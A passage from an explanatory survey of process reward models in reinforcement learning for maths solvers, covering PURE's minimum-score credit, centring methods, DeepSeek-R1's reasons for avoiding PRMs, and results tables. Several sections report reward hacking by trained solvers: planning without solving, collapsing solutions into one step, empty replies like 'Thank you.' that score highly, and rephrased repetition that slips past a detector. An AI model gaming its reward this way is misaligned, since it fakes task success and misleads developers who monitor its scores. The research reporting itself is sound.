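where Z makes the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1. With β = 0.1, an undeserved 0.5 multiplies a step's probability by e^5, or about 148, before the division by Z. Suppose a solver writes a correct step 99% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time. If the wrong step scores 0.5 higher than the correct one, its probability rises to 60%. With β = 1, it rises only to 1.6%. Real training may stop well short of this balance, so the 60% shows the direction of the change and is not a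 forecast.

Agrawal and colleagues use the formula to argue for reducing false positives, but it applies equally to false negatives because only the differences between scores matter. A correct step that the PRM marks down by 0.5 falls relative to competing steps by the same factor of 148.

### Adding up step scores

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) investigated why PRMs that work well in search often fail in training. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels, and it did well by the standards of the time. Its first-error F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, and using it to choose from 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. They then used its scores to train three Qwen solvers on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight solutions to each of 64 problems per update.

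Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, because early steps affect later ones. The next table shows the effect of this on a nine-step solution from the training run. The first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. This PRM marks a step as wrong by giving it a negative score.

| Step | PRM score | Credit with summed scores | Credit with low scores weighted more |
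|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The solution first goes wrong at step 5, but summing the step scores gives the planning steps large positive credit. Training then makes the solver more likely to plan and less likely to attempt the problem.

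Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get 0. Here, steps 1 to 7 would get −0.70. In practice, PURE approximates this by replacing each score r with

r × e^(−r/T) / (sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps)

and then adding up the results as usual. A smaller T gives the lowest score more weight. The last column of the table uses T = 1, and the training runs used 0.1.

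Using the lowest step score instead of the sum prevents good steps from outweighing a bad one and keeps extra steps from pushing the total beyond the range of a single score. But the method depends on the PRM giving its lowest score to the step that contains the error. If localisation bias puts that score on an early correct step, training barely penalises the real error.

### Three ways to earn reward without solving the problem

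Cheng and colleagues describe three degenerate behaviours, but they blame only one of them on summing.

When its reward was the sum of the step scores, the solver learned to plan without solving. One problem asked for the value of 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, which is 12. The solver wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about identities it might use. It ended with an instruction to add up the results and never calculated anything. This behaviour can arise without any of the four failures. In the nine-step solution, the PRM gave high scores to the planning steps and negative scores to the wrong ones, and the sum still favoured planning. Scoring bias would strengthen the effect if planning steps scored higher than equally correct calculations.

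In other runs, the solver wrote its whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that the PRM uses to divide solutions. The cause was the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts to see whether a solution did better than usual. An early version subtracted the average reward per step once for every step. If that average is 0.10 and two solutions each earn 0.80 in total, a solution with eight steps is left with 0 and a solution with one step is left with 0.70. This calculation caused the behaviour, not a fault in the PRM, but giving a whole solution a single score also removes the PRM's main advantage. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

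The most common behaviour in runs that used only the PRM was to give an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM gave these replies high scores. It reads from left to right, so its scores cannot reflect whether a solution follows. This is closest to error neglect, although the replies contain no mathematical error and fail only as complete answers.

Taking the minimum step score as the reward does not prevent one-line replies and may encourage them. A single case of over-criticism is enough to lower the minimum for a genuine ten-step solution, and a one-line reply has fewer steps where this can happen.

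### What the minimum achieved

Training with summed scores collapsed at update 25, even when Cheng and colleagues also checked some final answers. By update 80, the solver's average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The next table shows average accuracy for the best saved version of each solver. The last column is for solvers whose final answers were also checked on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems.

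| Solver | Before training (%) | PRM only, minimum (%) | Answer checks only (%) | PRM and some answer checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with the PRM also needed only about 30% as many updates as training with answer checks alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH. Most of the lead behind the combined method's 53.3% average comes from one small set, AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60.0%. On the other four sets, it averaged 46.0% and the other two about 45.3%. The smallest solver's lead does not depend on AMC 2023 in this way.

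Reward hacking still occurred in every run that relied on the PRM alone. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it began at update 270, when the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. A developer who saw only the PRM's scores would think training was going well. Cheng and colleagues noticed the problem because they also checked the answers, though they did not use those checks in training.

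Training can also collapse when the reward combines the PRM's scores with answer checks. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in such a run, the solver began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in right answers, and training collapsed within five updates. They tried withholding the answer reward from such solutions, but the solver learned to repeat itself in different words, which neither their repetition detector nor the PRM caught. Qwen's PRMs likewise accept almost all the redundant steps in PRMBench.

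### Short and passive solutions

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (January 2025) reports a related problem with a solver for mathematics questions that include images. The researchers trained the solver with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares rewards within a group of solutions to the same question. They tried two ways of combining a PRM's scores with the reward for a right answer. One added the average step score, and the other also used each step's individual score.

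Both solvers were less accurate than one trained on answers alone. Their solutions became shorter and had fewer steps, and the researchers describe the reasoning as more passive because it relied on the given conditions and simple patterns. A solver that attempts little gives the PRM less to mark down, but may not do enough to reach the right answer.

The researchers blame the PRM's training labels. In solutions with wrong answers, the steps after the first error almost always had negative labels, so the PRM learned to give late steps low scores. Low scores for correct late steps are over-criticism, and they teach the solver to stop early. The explanation fits the shorter solutions, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the PRM with different labels.

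They found that the PRM could still choose between solutions and spot errors during training, so they used only the sharp drops in its scores. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a right answer gets 1, or 0.5 if the score falls by at least 30% from one step to the next. The PRM therefore can't raise the reward for a wrong answer, and the flawed sine solution would get 0 despite its high scores. Over-criticism can still lower the reward for a correct solution, so the one for √242 would get only 0.5 because its score drops by 37% at the simplification.

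This rule improved the solver by an average of 6.8% across six benchmarks, compared with 3.1% for answer checks alone. Average accuracy was 58.2% with this rule and 56.3% when right answers with a sharp drop received no reward at all.

### Why DeepSeek trained without PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) gives three reasons why the Chinese company DeepSeek did not use a PRM for its reasoning model R1. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the process.

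The researchers accepted that PRMs help to rank solutions and guide searches, but found that the benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation. They published no measurements for this comparison. They also said that their failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

DeepSeek's researchers avoided outcome reward models as well as PRMs for reasoning tasks, and used programs to check answers and format instead. With these rewards, the accuracy of R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. They used learned reward models for general requests, where no program could check the answer, but only in the last 400 of one training stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

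### Keeping the final answer in charge

More recent work keeps the answer check and limits what a PRM can add to it. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, published such a method in April 2026. The solver writes several solutions to a problem, and each solution's training signal is

signal = advantage from the answer check + λ × adjusted PRM score

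The advantage measures a solution's result against the group average, and λ sets the PRM's influence. Solutions with right answers keep their full PRM score. The method subtracts the average PRM score of all wrong solutions to a problem from the score of each one, which the researchers call centring.

In the paper's example, the solver had to find the largest possible value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81, but the solver assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75. The PRM gave this fluent but wrong solution a score of 0.736, while the wrong solutions averaged 0.643. Centring subtracted that average, which left a bonus of only 0.093.

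The method also penalises scores that vary within groups of three steps. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 count as about 0.47 instead of their average of 0.70. The penalty does little against error neglect when the scores stay steady, so the flawed sine solution would still score about 0.94 before centring.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a version of a Qwen PRM. The table gives accuracy with eight solutions per training problem, averaged over ten runs.

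| Reward | MATH-500 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks only | 68.4 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| With PRM, no centring | 67.8 | 54.0 | 30.8 |
| With PRM, no penalty for varying scores | 71.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| Full method | 74.9 | 59.0 | 35.1 |

Without centring, the PRM slightly lowered accuracy on two of these sets but raised it on AMC 2023. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, the full method reached 81.5% on MATH-500, the best result there, but scored 57.0% on AMC 2023, nine points below a solver trained on answer checks alone. The comparison also does not count the computation needed to run the PRM.

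Centring subtracts an amount only from wrong solutions, which widens the gap in reward between right and wrong ones. The paper argues that centring reduces random noise without changing the average direction of training, which would be true if it subtracted the same amount from every solution to a problem. The results suggest that the gap matters. With four solutions per problem, subtracting a common average from all of them gave 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for the full method.

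Centring also offers little protection on the hardest problems. If every solution in a group is wrong, the answer check gives no signal, and the solver learns only from the PRM's ranking of wrong solutions. The solver would then become more likely to produce the solution with the answer 0.75, because that solution scored above the average.

### Training with a less lenient PRM

Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to train a solver, Qwen2.5-1.5B, once with the original Qwen PRM and once with their retrained version, which accepts fewer wrong steps.

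| Problem set | Original PRM (%) | Retrained PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| MATH-500 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| Minerva Math | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AIME | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but the 1.6-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to eight problems, and accuracy fell slightly on two harder sets. Agrawal and colleagues give no results for the solver before training, or for a solver trained on answers alone, so the table does not show whether either PRM was worth using.

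The absolute scores are also low. For comparison, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained a Qwen model a third of the size on GSM8K's own training problems. It reached 53.8% with answer checks alone and 63.7% with step rewards alone. However, a program computed the step rewards by matching each step to a reference solution, so the second result is not evidence about PRMs.

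Agrawal and colleagues report only final accuracy, not how the PRM's scores and the share of correct answers changed during training, so it is unclear whether a PRM with fewer false positives would delay the kind of reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues saw at update 270.
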